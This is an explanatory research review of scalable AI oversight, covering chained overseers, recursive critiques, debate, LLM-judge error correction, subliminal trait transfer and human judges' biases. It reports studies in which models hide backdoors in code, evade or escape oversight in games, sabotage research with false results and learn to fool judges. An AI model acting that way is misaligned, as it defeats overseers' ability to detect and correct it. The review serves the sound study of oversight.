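Equal ratings give each side a 50 per cent chance. A lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one, or about 91 per cent.

These ratings measure skill at one oversight game. Engels and colleagues relate them to a general rating, based on scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. In their model, a slightly higher general rating doesn't improve the game rating of a system too weak to play. Above some threshold, the game rating rises in a straight line with the general rating, then levels off. The slope of that line, the number of game points gained per general point, can differ between overseeing and evading.

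A chain of n steps divides the general gap into n equal parts. Every step has to succeed, so the chance for the whole chain is the product

P(n) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

If both slopes are 1, every step has the same odds, and the product becomes

P(n) = (1 + 10^((D − G + G/n) / 400))⁻ⁿ.

G is the gap in general capability between the first overseer and the final model. D is the final model's rating at evading oversight in the game minus the first overseer's rating at overseeing.

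If G is 400 and D is 0, the final model is much more capable in general, but no better at evading detection than the first overseer is at catching it.

| Steps | General gap at each step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 400 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 200 | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 133 | 82.3% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 100 | 84.9% | 52.0% |
| 10 | 40 | 88.8% | 30.6% |

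Adding a second step helps because overseers are more likely to win two easy contests than one hard one. Beyond two steps, the extra contests lower the overall chance of success more than the smaller gaps raise it. The success rate at each step stays below 91 per cent however small the steps become, because in this example an overseer has a 400-point lead over an equally capable opponent.

That lead makes a chain worthwhile. If overseer and opponent were evenly matched at equal capability (D = G = 400), one step would succeed 9.1 per cent of the time and two steps only 5.8 per cent. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is always best in this case. A chain of near-equals therefore helps only if the game favours the overseer, as debate would if refuting a lie is easier than telling one. When the overseer's advantage is very large, the best step size approaches 400 / ln 10, or about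 174 points.

### Four games between real models

Engels and colleagues estimated the slopes by having language models play four games against each other. The last column gives the estimated success of the best chain across a general gap of 400 points.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | Pick the right side after three rounds of argument | 51.7% |
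| Mafia | As one of five villagers, help find the hidden Mafia member | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that the other model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7 per cent is barely above the 50 per cent a judge would get by guessing. It is far higher than the rates for the other games, but random play almost never wins those. The change with model capability is more encouraging. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges. The debaters' rating stayed flat, as expected when two debaters work against each other. On BoolQ, another set of questions, the judges barely improved either.

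In Backdoor Code, the evader gained more from general capability than the overseer did, because stronger models produced working backdoors more often. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those from weaker models.

The percentages are not forecasts for a real chain. The tested models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so a 400-point gap is outside the data. The models also evaded oversight only because their prompts told them to. The calculation treats each step of the chain as a single game, but a real step would involve training on thousands of verdicts, where a judge's systematic errors matter more than its average accuracy.

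### When every level makes the same mistake

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the steps are independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may depend on each other, which could make errors either compound or shrink.

In the four-step chain above, each step succeeds 84.9 per cent of the time. If failures are independent, the whole chain succeeds 52.0 per cent of the time. If all four overseers fail in the same cases, it succeeds 84.9 per cent of the time. Shared errors therefore improve the chain's odds of success, though that doesn't necessarily make them harmless.

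But the chance of catching a particular flaw can be much lower than the average. If all four overseers assume that every fourth year is a leap year, none of them will catch a calendar program that wrongly includes 29 February 2100. Smaller steps or more overseers of the same kind would not help.

The product also treats one failure as the end of the chain, though a later and more capable overseer might notice what its predecessor missed. Such a correction is plausible when the models err in different ways, but impossible when they all hold the same false belief. The product therefore probably overstates the risk of failure in a varied chain and understates the risk from flaws that every level shares. Since models' errors overlap considerably, the understatement seems more serious.

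### Critiques of critiques

A chain can also consist of layers of criticism, with a person judging only the last layer. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, start from the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one. They suggest that checking a critique may likewise be easier than writing it, and so on at each further level. For example, a long proof is hard to review, but a critique that has already picked out the key steps is easier to assess.

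Their procedure works like this:

1. Two responses answer the same question.
2. Each of two critiques compares the responses and gives its own answer.
3. A second-level critique compares the two critiques, with the responses still in view, and gives an answer.
4. A third-level critique compares two second-level ones in the same way.

Unlike debaters, the critics have no side to defend. They can reject both of the texts they compare or accept both.

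Wen and colleagues first tried this with 32 people and five tests of 64 multiple-choice questions each. Accuracy rose at each level. On school mathematics it was 66.3 per cent for responses, 82.5 for critiques and 90.6 for second-level critiques. But a second-level critique also takes more work, because it draws on two responses and two critiques. A majority vote among first-level critiques, which took a similar amount of effort, scored 86.6 per cent. Across the five tests, second-level critiques beat such votes by between 0 and 4 points, or fewer than three questions out of 64. Third-level critiques, tried on two of the tests, beat the best vote by 2.6 and 3.9 points.

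In the more relevant experiment, people judged the work of AI systems that were better at the task than them. The figures are the percentage of questions people answered correctly.

| Test and AI system | Person alone | After reading AI answers | After AI critiques | After AI critiques of critiques |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
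| English, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, Qwen2.5-72B | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

In ten of the twelve comparisons, people were more accurate than the AI output they had just read, by up to 8.6 points. This is some evidence that a weaker judge can improve on a stronger system's work. But most of people's gain over working alone came from reading the AI's answers. Further layers raised or lowered accuracy by a few points, and in three of the four rows people did worse with the last layer than with the one before it.

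The experiment also left out systematic errors, which matter most for a chain. Wen and colleagues removed every question that a model always got wrong or always got right, because such questions gave the critics no differences to work with. The results therefore apply only to errors that the model makes some of the time.

When AI systems did all the critiquing, the extra levels rarely helped. Wen and colleagues broke down the results for Qwen2.5-14B by what the critic had in front of it:

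| What the critic compares | Correct at the first level | Correct at the second level | Correct at the third level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two right texts | 98.4% | 97.1% | 98.9% |
| One right, one wrong | 55.5% | 55.7% | 52.3% |
| Two wrong texts | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |

The critic nearly always followed the two texts when they agreed, even if they were wrong, and did little better than chance when they disagreed. Even a long chain of such critics adds hardly any scrutiny. These are small models from 2024, and current ones are presumably much better at choosing between a right and a wrong text. It is less clear that they would reject two wrong texts that agree, since the critic would have to find an error that every earlier step had missed.

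### Who judges the judge?

If an AI judge needs oversight, its overseer seems to need oversight too, and so on without end. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes legal controls for AI agents, connects this problem to the Roman poet Juvenal's question of who guards the guardians. The judge and debaters might also work together against the aims of the people overseeing them.

The same proposal suggests one way to limit the damage from a bad overseer, using an AI component that learns from a responsible person's past decisions. The component may block an agent's action, narrow it or ask for further approval, but only the person may approve it. A faulty component can obstruct good actions or fail to block bad ones, but it can't authorise anything. The chain of overseers therefore ends with a person, which works only as long as that person can judge the cases that reach them.

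Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that the regress of overseers can't end in a guarantee. The argument relies on Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour is safe.

To see why, suppose such a checker existed. For any program A, we could write a program B that runs A and then, if A finishes, does something safe. If a program that never produces anything doesn't count as safe, B is safe exactly when A stops. The checker could therefore tell whether any given program stops, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. If doing nothing counts as safe, the same argument works if B does something unsafe instead.

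Gumbau Mezquita extends this to systems that rewrite their own code, and to a "supervisory tower". M₀ is the system people want to control, M₁ supervises M₀, M₂ supervises M₁, and so on. A supervisor that inspects only a limited part of the behaviour of the system below can miss violations elsewhere. A supervisor general enough to represent all of that behaviour is the kind of system that no algorithm can certify. Adding another level leaves the same problem, so every finite tower has an uncertified system at the top.

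Gumbau Mezquita overstates one step in the argument, claiming that no algorithm can decide whether a system known to be safe now will still be safe after its next change. The theorem behind this claim covers all systems, including those that are unsafe to begin with, and the question can become decidable once a system is known to be safe. In the paper's own example, a program is "safe" if it gives an output for every input, and the change removes every output except one, so a program that is safe now will certainly be unsafe afterwards. For other kinds of change, the question remains undecidable even when the system is known to be safe.

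The tower also assumes that every supervisor keeps modifying itself. A frozen judge does not modify itself, though the developer changes it between generations. Rice's theorem applies to ordinary software as much as to AI, yet programmers can still prove particular programs correct, because the theorem only rules out a single method that works for all programs. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search could in principle check any one fixed, finite system, and that whether a real system ever fails is an empirical question.

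The natural reply is that oversight only has to be likely to work on the cases that arise, not proven to work for every possible program. The paper's construction of a system that always escapes detection depends on knowing in advance which inputs the overseer will inspect. If the overseer picks them at random, a system that misbehaves on 1 per cent of inputs has a 4.9 per cent chance of passing 300 checks (0.99³⁰⁰).

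Some recent work follows this approach. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) lets a person accept a model's answer only on the basis of checks that each have a bounded chance of passing a false claim. If that chance is at most one in four and the checks are independent, a false claim passes five checks less than 0.1 per cent of the time. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses conformal methods. In their standard form, these methods set a threshold from past cases with known outcomes so that the error rate on similar new cases stays below a chosen level.

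This reply convincingly answers the undecidability argument, but its proponents must then show that the odds are good. Random checks are nearly useless against rare disasters. A system that misbehaves on one input in a million will pass 300 checks 99.97 per cent of the time. Checks are also not independent when the checkers share errors, and a guarantee about similar cases may be weak evidence about a new and more capable model.

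Existing safety standards indicate how low a chain's failure rate may need to be. Engels and colleagues point out that US rules require fewer than one aircraft fatality per 100,000 hours and, for nuclear reactors, a core-damage risk below one in 10,000 per year. The best chain in the worked example fails 42 per cent of the time, and developers would have to repeat the process for new systems. Even if each chain had only a 1 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others, 69 attempts would give an even chance of at least one failure.

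### Do a judge's defects pass to the models it trains?

In a chain, a judge's verdicts shape the model that replaces it, so its defects may continue after the developer retires it. A simple calculation shows why the rate of inheritance matters. Let dₖ be the share of cases that the kth judge gets wrong in some systematic way, r the fraction of those errors that its successor inherits, and e the share of new errors that each generation adds. Then

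dₖ₊₁ = r × dₖ + e.

If e is 1 percentage point, the error rate levels off at 2 per cent when r is 0.5 and at 10 per cent when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the error rate keeps growing. r can be that high because a model that learns to exploit a judge's rare error may make that error in most of its answers.

A model usually inherits a mistake because its judge rewards that mistake. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a model can also pick up a trait from training data that has no visible connection with it. A "teacher" model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on these numbers came to prefer owls too. Misaligned behaviour could pass in the same way, through data that appeared harmless. The researchers saw the effect only when teacher and student shared a base model, the starting point from which a developer fine-tunes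 different versions. A judge that is a copy of the model in training meets this condition.

A judge normally gives the student scores or preferences, not training text, so its influence passes through a much narrower channel. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge could still pass on a trait. One copy of Qwen2.5-7B wrote five number sequences for each prompt. Another copy, instructed to love cats, lions or pandas, acted as judge. The researchers picked the sequence whose probability these instructions raised the most, marked it as "preferred", and trained the student on these preferences. They trained a comparison student on the same preferences in reverse.

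Under one common training method, the first student was more inclined than the comparison student to name the judge's favourite animal on 82 per cent of questions when the favourite was cats, 96 per cent when it was lions and 52 per cent when it was pandas. Chance would give 50 per cent. In a second round with the same judge, the gap between the two students widened by 42 to 65 per cent when they trained by imitation, but shrank under the other method. The effect also became unreliable when the judge stated its choice in words, as most AI judges do. When the judge's bias came only from its prompt, students ended up less inclined towards its favourite animal than the comparison students.

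Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, studied something closer to ordinary training with an AI judge. Their students wrote invented words or numbers and received only a score from the judge. The researchers compared pairs of students whose judges preferred different animals. In 17 of 46 set-ups, the students' preferences diverged detectably in the direction of their judges' preferences. The shifts were small, with an average one changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by a factor of about 1.07. In two set-ups, the researchers removed only the difference between the two judges' scores, and the effect disappeared.

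Kim and Choi then gave judges a preference for rude, harsh or persuasive answers. Some students came to describe themselves as ruder or harsher, and their implied choices shifted by up to one percentage point. In two of the twelve set-ups, the students had moved against the judge's preference by the end of training. Kim and Choi detected no transfer of the animal preferences when the judge came from another model family or was a larger model, even one from the student's own family.

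Other evidence suggests that the hidden route is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the original kind of experiment with open-weight models. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small add-on instead of the model's own weights. The effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. In one test, a model mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when given the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) used in training, but in only 12.9 per cent when there was none. The baseline was 8.9 per cent. These students learned from a teacher's text, so the results don't directly contradict Kim and Choi, but they are a reason not to assume that hidden traits will pass reliably from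 one generation to the next.

The traits in this research are also simple. Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues consider this a limitation of their study and don't yet know how the transfer works. There is also little evidence about longer chains. In one test by Magistrali and colleagues with verdicts in words, the judge was itself a student that had picked up its favourite animal from a biased teacher's number sequences. Its prompt didn't mention the animal. The students it trained were more inclined than the comparison students to name that animal on 70 per cent of questions for pandas, 58 per cent for lions and none for cats. These results are too mixed, and the chain too short, to estimate r over several generations.

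Using a judge with a different base model seems a sensible precaution against hidden transfer, but it doesn't prevent ordinary inheritance. If a judge rewards confident language, the model it trains will learn to write that way, whichever company built the judge. When that model becomes a judge, it may favour confident writing too, because judges tend to favour familiar text.

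## How much human judgment does the scheme still need?

If every model in a chain favours confident writing, the models can agree on a confident answer that is wrong. They would also agree if it were right, so their agreement doesn't show whether the answer is correct. Kohli could tell how often a unanimous panel of nine judges was wrong only because people had labelled the items.

Ranking models by their agreement with a weaker judge can even put them in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks other models by comparing their answers with its own. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. The judge is wrong on the other 20 questions, so it marks right answers there as wrong and wrong answers as right. It gives A 95 per cent and B 85 per cent, when their true scores are 85 and 95. *Limits to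 scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that the order always reverses on yes-or-no questions if every model is right wherever the judge is right. Real models' correct answers overlap less neatly, but the ranking was still badly distorted when Llama 3 70B, with 79 per cent accuracy, judged the ten best models on the knowledge test MMLU.

A developer therefore needs some trusted labels, meaning verdicts from people or a ground truth. A model's labels are a poor substitute. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, human experts scored 15 of the 54 code directories in a test of code quality, and a model calibrated against those experts scored the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures mostly compare one model's judgments with another's.

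### Correcting a judge's pass rate

With trusted labels for a sample of answers, a developer can estimate two properties of the judge. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of wrong answers it rejects. If θ is the share of all answers that are correct, the judge's pass rate p is

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

The first term is the correct answers it accepts and the second is the wrong ones. Solving for θ gives

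θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for imperfect screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI judges. Suppose a judge accepts 80 per cent of all answers, and is known to accept 95 per cent of correct ones and reject 60 per cent of wrong ones. The true share of correct answers is (0.8 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.6 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.4 / 0.55, or about 73 per cent. Of every 100 answers, the 80 that the judge accepts include about 69 of the 73 correct ones and 11 of the 27 wrong ones.

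The pass rate by itself says very little. All of these judges pass 80 per cent of answers:

| Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | True share of correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 60% | 73% |
| 95% | 40% | 57% |
| 95% | 20% | 0% |
| 80% | 60% | 100% |

The correction is only as precise as the estimates of q₀ and q₁. If the judge can mark an unlimited number of answers, the remaining variance of θ is approximately

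[(1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀) / m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁) / m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²,

where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct answers that people have labelled. With 100 of each, the method of Lee and colleagues gives a 95 per cent interval of about 66 to 81 per cent for the judge in the example. Halving the width would take roughly four times as many labels.

Finding 100 wrong answers can be the most laborious part of measuring how often the judge misses the model's mistakes, and the work grows as the model improves. People have to label about 370 random answers if 27 per cent are wrong, but about 10,000 if only 1 per cent are.

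The error rates also go out of date. Lee and colleagues show that the correction can remain unbiased when the labelled answers differ from the ones being judged, but only if q₀ and q₁ stay the same, and training a model against the judge changes them. For example, suppose a judge accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and rejects 70 per cent of wrong ones, and a model that is right 70 per cent of the time learns to fool it without becoming more accurate. If the model's pass rate rises to 94 per cent, the old error rates give a corrected score of 107 per cent, which is obviously wrong. If the pass rate rises only to 84 per cent, the corrected score is a plausible 90 per cent. A developer has to keep collecting new labels during training to detect this error.

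### Can a judge add to a small set of human labels?

Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether a model's failure rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that combines a large set of the judge's verdicts with a small set of human labels, which are used to estimate the judge's error rates. The test allows for uncertainty in those estimates, so that the risk of approving an unsafe model stays below a chosen level.

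Suppose the limit is 25 per cent and the acceptable risk is 5 per cent. There are 100 human labels, 25 of them for failures, and 10,000 verdicts from the judge that catches 60 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 5 per cent of good answers. The formula of Feng and colleagues, with a standard approximation for the human labels alone, gives these requirements:

| Evidence | Measured failure rate needed for approval |
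| --- | --- |
| 10,000 verdicts, judge's error rates known exactly | Below 24% |
| 100 human labels alone | Below 18% |
| 10,000 verdicts, error rates estimated from the 100 labels | Below 16% |

In this case the developer would do better to ignore the judge. Feng and colleagues prove that their test beats human labels alone only when the judge is good enough. They call the difference between the first and last rows the "Oracle Gap".

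Better statistical methods can somewhat reduce the need for human judgment. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts the judge's error rates to a plausible range and estimates them separately for different levels of the judge's confidence. The method reduced mean squared error by up to about 30 per cent compared with the best alternative, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. It still needs human labels to set the plausible range.

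### Why a judge of equal ability can at best halve the labels

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on all such corrections. A common one starts with the judge's average verdict on many unlabelled answers, then adds the average difference between the true score and the verdict on the labelled ones. Its value depends on r, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. However many verdicts the judge supplies, they can make n trusted labels worth at most

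n / (1 − r²)

labels without a judge. Let a be the share of the judge's verdicts that are correct, and b the share of the evaluated model's answers that are correct.

**Theorem.** If 0.5 ≤ a ≤ b, then r² ≤ 0.5. No unbiased method can therefore make n trusted labels worth more than 2n.

To see where the limit comes from, suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge gives 90 correct verdicts, so each makes 10 mistakes. If the judge rejects x right answers, it accepts 10 − x wrong ones and catches the other x. Half of its rejections are therefore mistaken, whatever x is. In the best case, x is 10, r² is 0.44, and 100 labels are as useful as 180 would be without the judge. This gain approaches a factor of two as both models approach perfection. If the judge makes more mistakes than the model, more than half of its rejections are mistaken.

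The theorem assumes that every answer is simply right or wrong, that people label a random sample, and that the method is right on average without modelling individual questions. Letting the judge give probabilities doesn't raise the limit for the standard correction. The most important condition, a ≤ b, suits tasks where judging is about as hard as answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could at best quadruple the value of the labels.

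Dorner and colleagues tested binary verdicts on MMLU and MT-Bench, a comparison of chatbot answers. The verdicts more than doubled the value of the labels only when the best models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU, the factor was often well below two.

Debate could remove the limit of two by making the judge more accurate than the model it judges. In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues with the larger Qwen pair, about 26 of every 100 programs were wrong, and the judge gave only 12 or 13 wrong verdicts after a debate, so the limit no longer applies there. With those rounded counts, the formula still gives a factor of only about 1.8 after debate, compared with 1.2 after consultancy. That is an improvement, but a developer would still need more than half as many labels as without a judge.

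The theorem applies to measuring a model's accuracy. It sets no minimum number of labels for training through debate, because a model can learn from rewards that are often wrong as long as they favour correct answers overall. The developer still has to measure the trained model's accuracy to know whether the training worked.

### How little of a debate does a judge have to read?

Theoretical work on debate gives much more hope that little human effort will be needed. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must look up, in the question or the transcript, to be sure of the right verdict. As in doubly-efficient debate, one debater writes out every step of a computation and the other names a step it claims is wrong. If there are m steps, each combining two earlier bits, the judge reads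 the number of the disputed step, which takes log₂ m bits, and then looks up the step's result and its two inputs.

The total is log₂ m + 3 bits, or about 23 for a million steps. The same method works on the judge's own task. If judging a debate takes a long computation, one debater can write that out too and let the other challenge a single step. This leads to the theorem that a judge making O(log n) look-ups, meaning at most a constant multiple of log n, can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with the addition of a short hint that depends only on the question's length, so limiting the judge to so few look-ups rules out almost none of the problems debate could otherwise decide.

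The judge can't manage with many fewer look-ups. With k look-ups, it can reach at most 2ᵏ different positions, so if all n bits of a question matter, it needs at least log₂ n look-ups. For a million bits that is about 20, the figure the paper gives for a problem of any difficulty. But 20 is the minimum, and the theorem allows a multiple of it. If the judging procedure takes n² steps, the method needs about 43 look-ups.

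These look-ups are also very different from human judgments. In most of them, the judge only reads the number of the disputed step, and the theorem assumes that the judge never makes a mistake. If each look-up had an independent 1 per cent chance of error, all 23 would be correct only 79 per cent of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the debaters have limited computing power or the judge has to ask about human values. Their result therefore doesn't contradict Dorner and colleagues' result, which is about how many labels are needed to measure an imperfect judge.

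*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to counting human judgments. Its protocol applies to the same stable arguments as prover-estimator debate. One debater divides a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The opponent either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims or picks one to debate in the next round. A person judges only the last subclaim.

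Suppose a debater says that two thirds of the papers on a subject support a conclusion, when at most half do. The debater must have falsely described at least a sixth of all the papers. An opponent that picks at random from the papers said to be supportive has at least a 1/4 chance of finding one of these (1/6 divided by 2/3). If the argument has three such levels, the chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom is 1 in 64. It would take about 190 debates, each ending with a human judgment, to have a 95 per cent chance of catching the lie. With 99 papers at each level, checking everything would take about 970,000 judgments.

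Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box, with no structure that the debaters could use. The number of queries has to grow as ρᵈ, where ρ is the fragility of the argument (4 in this example) and d is the number of levels. In the method with 23 look-ups, the opponent has unlimited computing power and knows which step is wrong, whereas here it has to search for that step. Like the earlier theorems about debate, this one assumes the human answers are correct.

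### Human input in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, show what one would need if it relied on debate. Most of them work at UK AISI. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

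1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a set limit.
4. The system can't cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

The sketch makes three main assumptions. The models must not avoid winning strategies to escape being trained on them. The protocol must prevent obfuscated arguments. The human input must reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that people actually judge. This input may come from a model that imitates people, as long as it meets the same standard.

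Much of the design lowers the standard that human input has to meet. The agent works in an offline data centre for about twelve hours at a time and sends back something like a research paper, and then the developer resets the data centre. Another copy can advise researchers but can't run code. The questions exclude value judgments, and Buhl and colleagues choose subjects on which they expect people to be less systematically biased. Occasional mistakes are tolerable because a few can't do much damage. But the third claim depends on continuous training, so the developer would need sound human judgments for as long as it used the system.

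Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally for departing from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers consider hazards over a system's whole life. An argument about honesty at the end of training covers only some of those hazards.

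### How reliable are the human judges?

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether debaters can sway people with style alone. Two models debated who committed the crime in a detective story, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In the manipulated versions, one side used jargon, padding, logical fallacies or anchoring, which exploits people's attachment to the first information they receive. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a suspect.

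The tricks moved verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The estimated effects of the four individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant. The average probably overstates what a typical trick would do, because the researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it had swayed at least one of six AI judges and moved none the other way. But they told the debaters which tricks to use rather than training them, and training could find tricks that work better on people.

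People judged correctly 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an effect of speaking order, but each story used only one order. The difference may only show that one pair of stories was easier than the other. Overall, people were right a little over half the time, not much better than guessing, as in the debates that Carro and colleagues staged.

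Only 30 per cent of people who saw a manipulated debate correctly identified the manipulated side. Those who did chose that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else. People whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, and the others 46 per cent. Asking judges to check the evidence first might therefore help, though careful people may be more likely to do that without being asked.

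Human judges can also go wrong without any manipulation. In the first experiment in *Confirmation bias*, 192 people answered difficult questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban with help from GPT-3.5. The model's own answers were right 75 per cent of the time. People were right about 56 per cent of the time before talking to it and 71 per cent afterwards, so they would have done better by copying it. Reading arguments for both answers didn't raise overall accuracy, but it did help when the model was wrong, which is when oversight matters. That last result comes from an analysis the researchers hadn't planned.

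In the second experiment, 106 people saw an answer from GPT-4, also right 75 per cent of the time, and then spent about twenty minutes per question researching it online. Their final answers were right 73 to 74 per cent of the time. The research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, including when they earned a $15 bonus for each right answer. Ten other people who researched the questions without seeing the model's answer also averaged 73 per cent, but the best two scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the 106. These models are old, and a stronger one would probably be right more often, which could make the bias worse by giving people more reason to trust it.

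This matters because the correction formula treats human labels as the truth. The judge in the earlier example passes 80 per cent of answers when 73 per cent are correct. Suppose the people labelling the sample see its verdicts and are persuaded that half of the wrong answers it accepted are correct. They will record its specificity as 75 per cent when it is really 60. The corrected score will then be 78 per cent, the share of answers that the labellers believe are correct. If people labelled the answers before seeing the judge's verdicts, this would be less likely, but it wouldn't remove mistakes that people and the judge both make independently.
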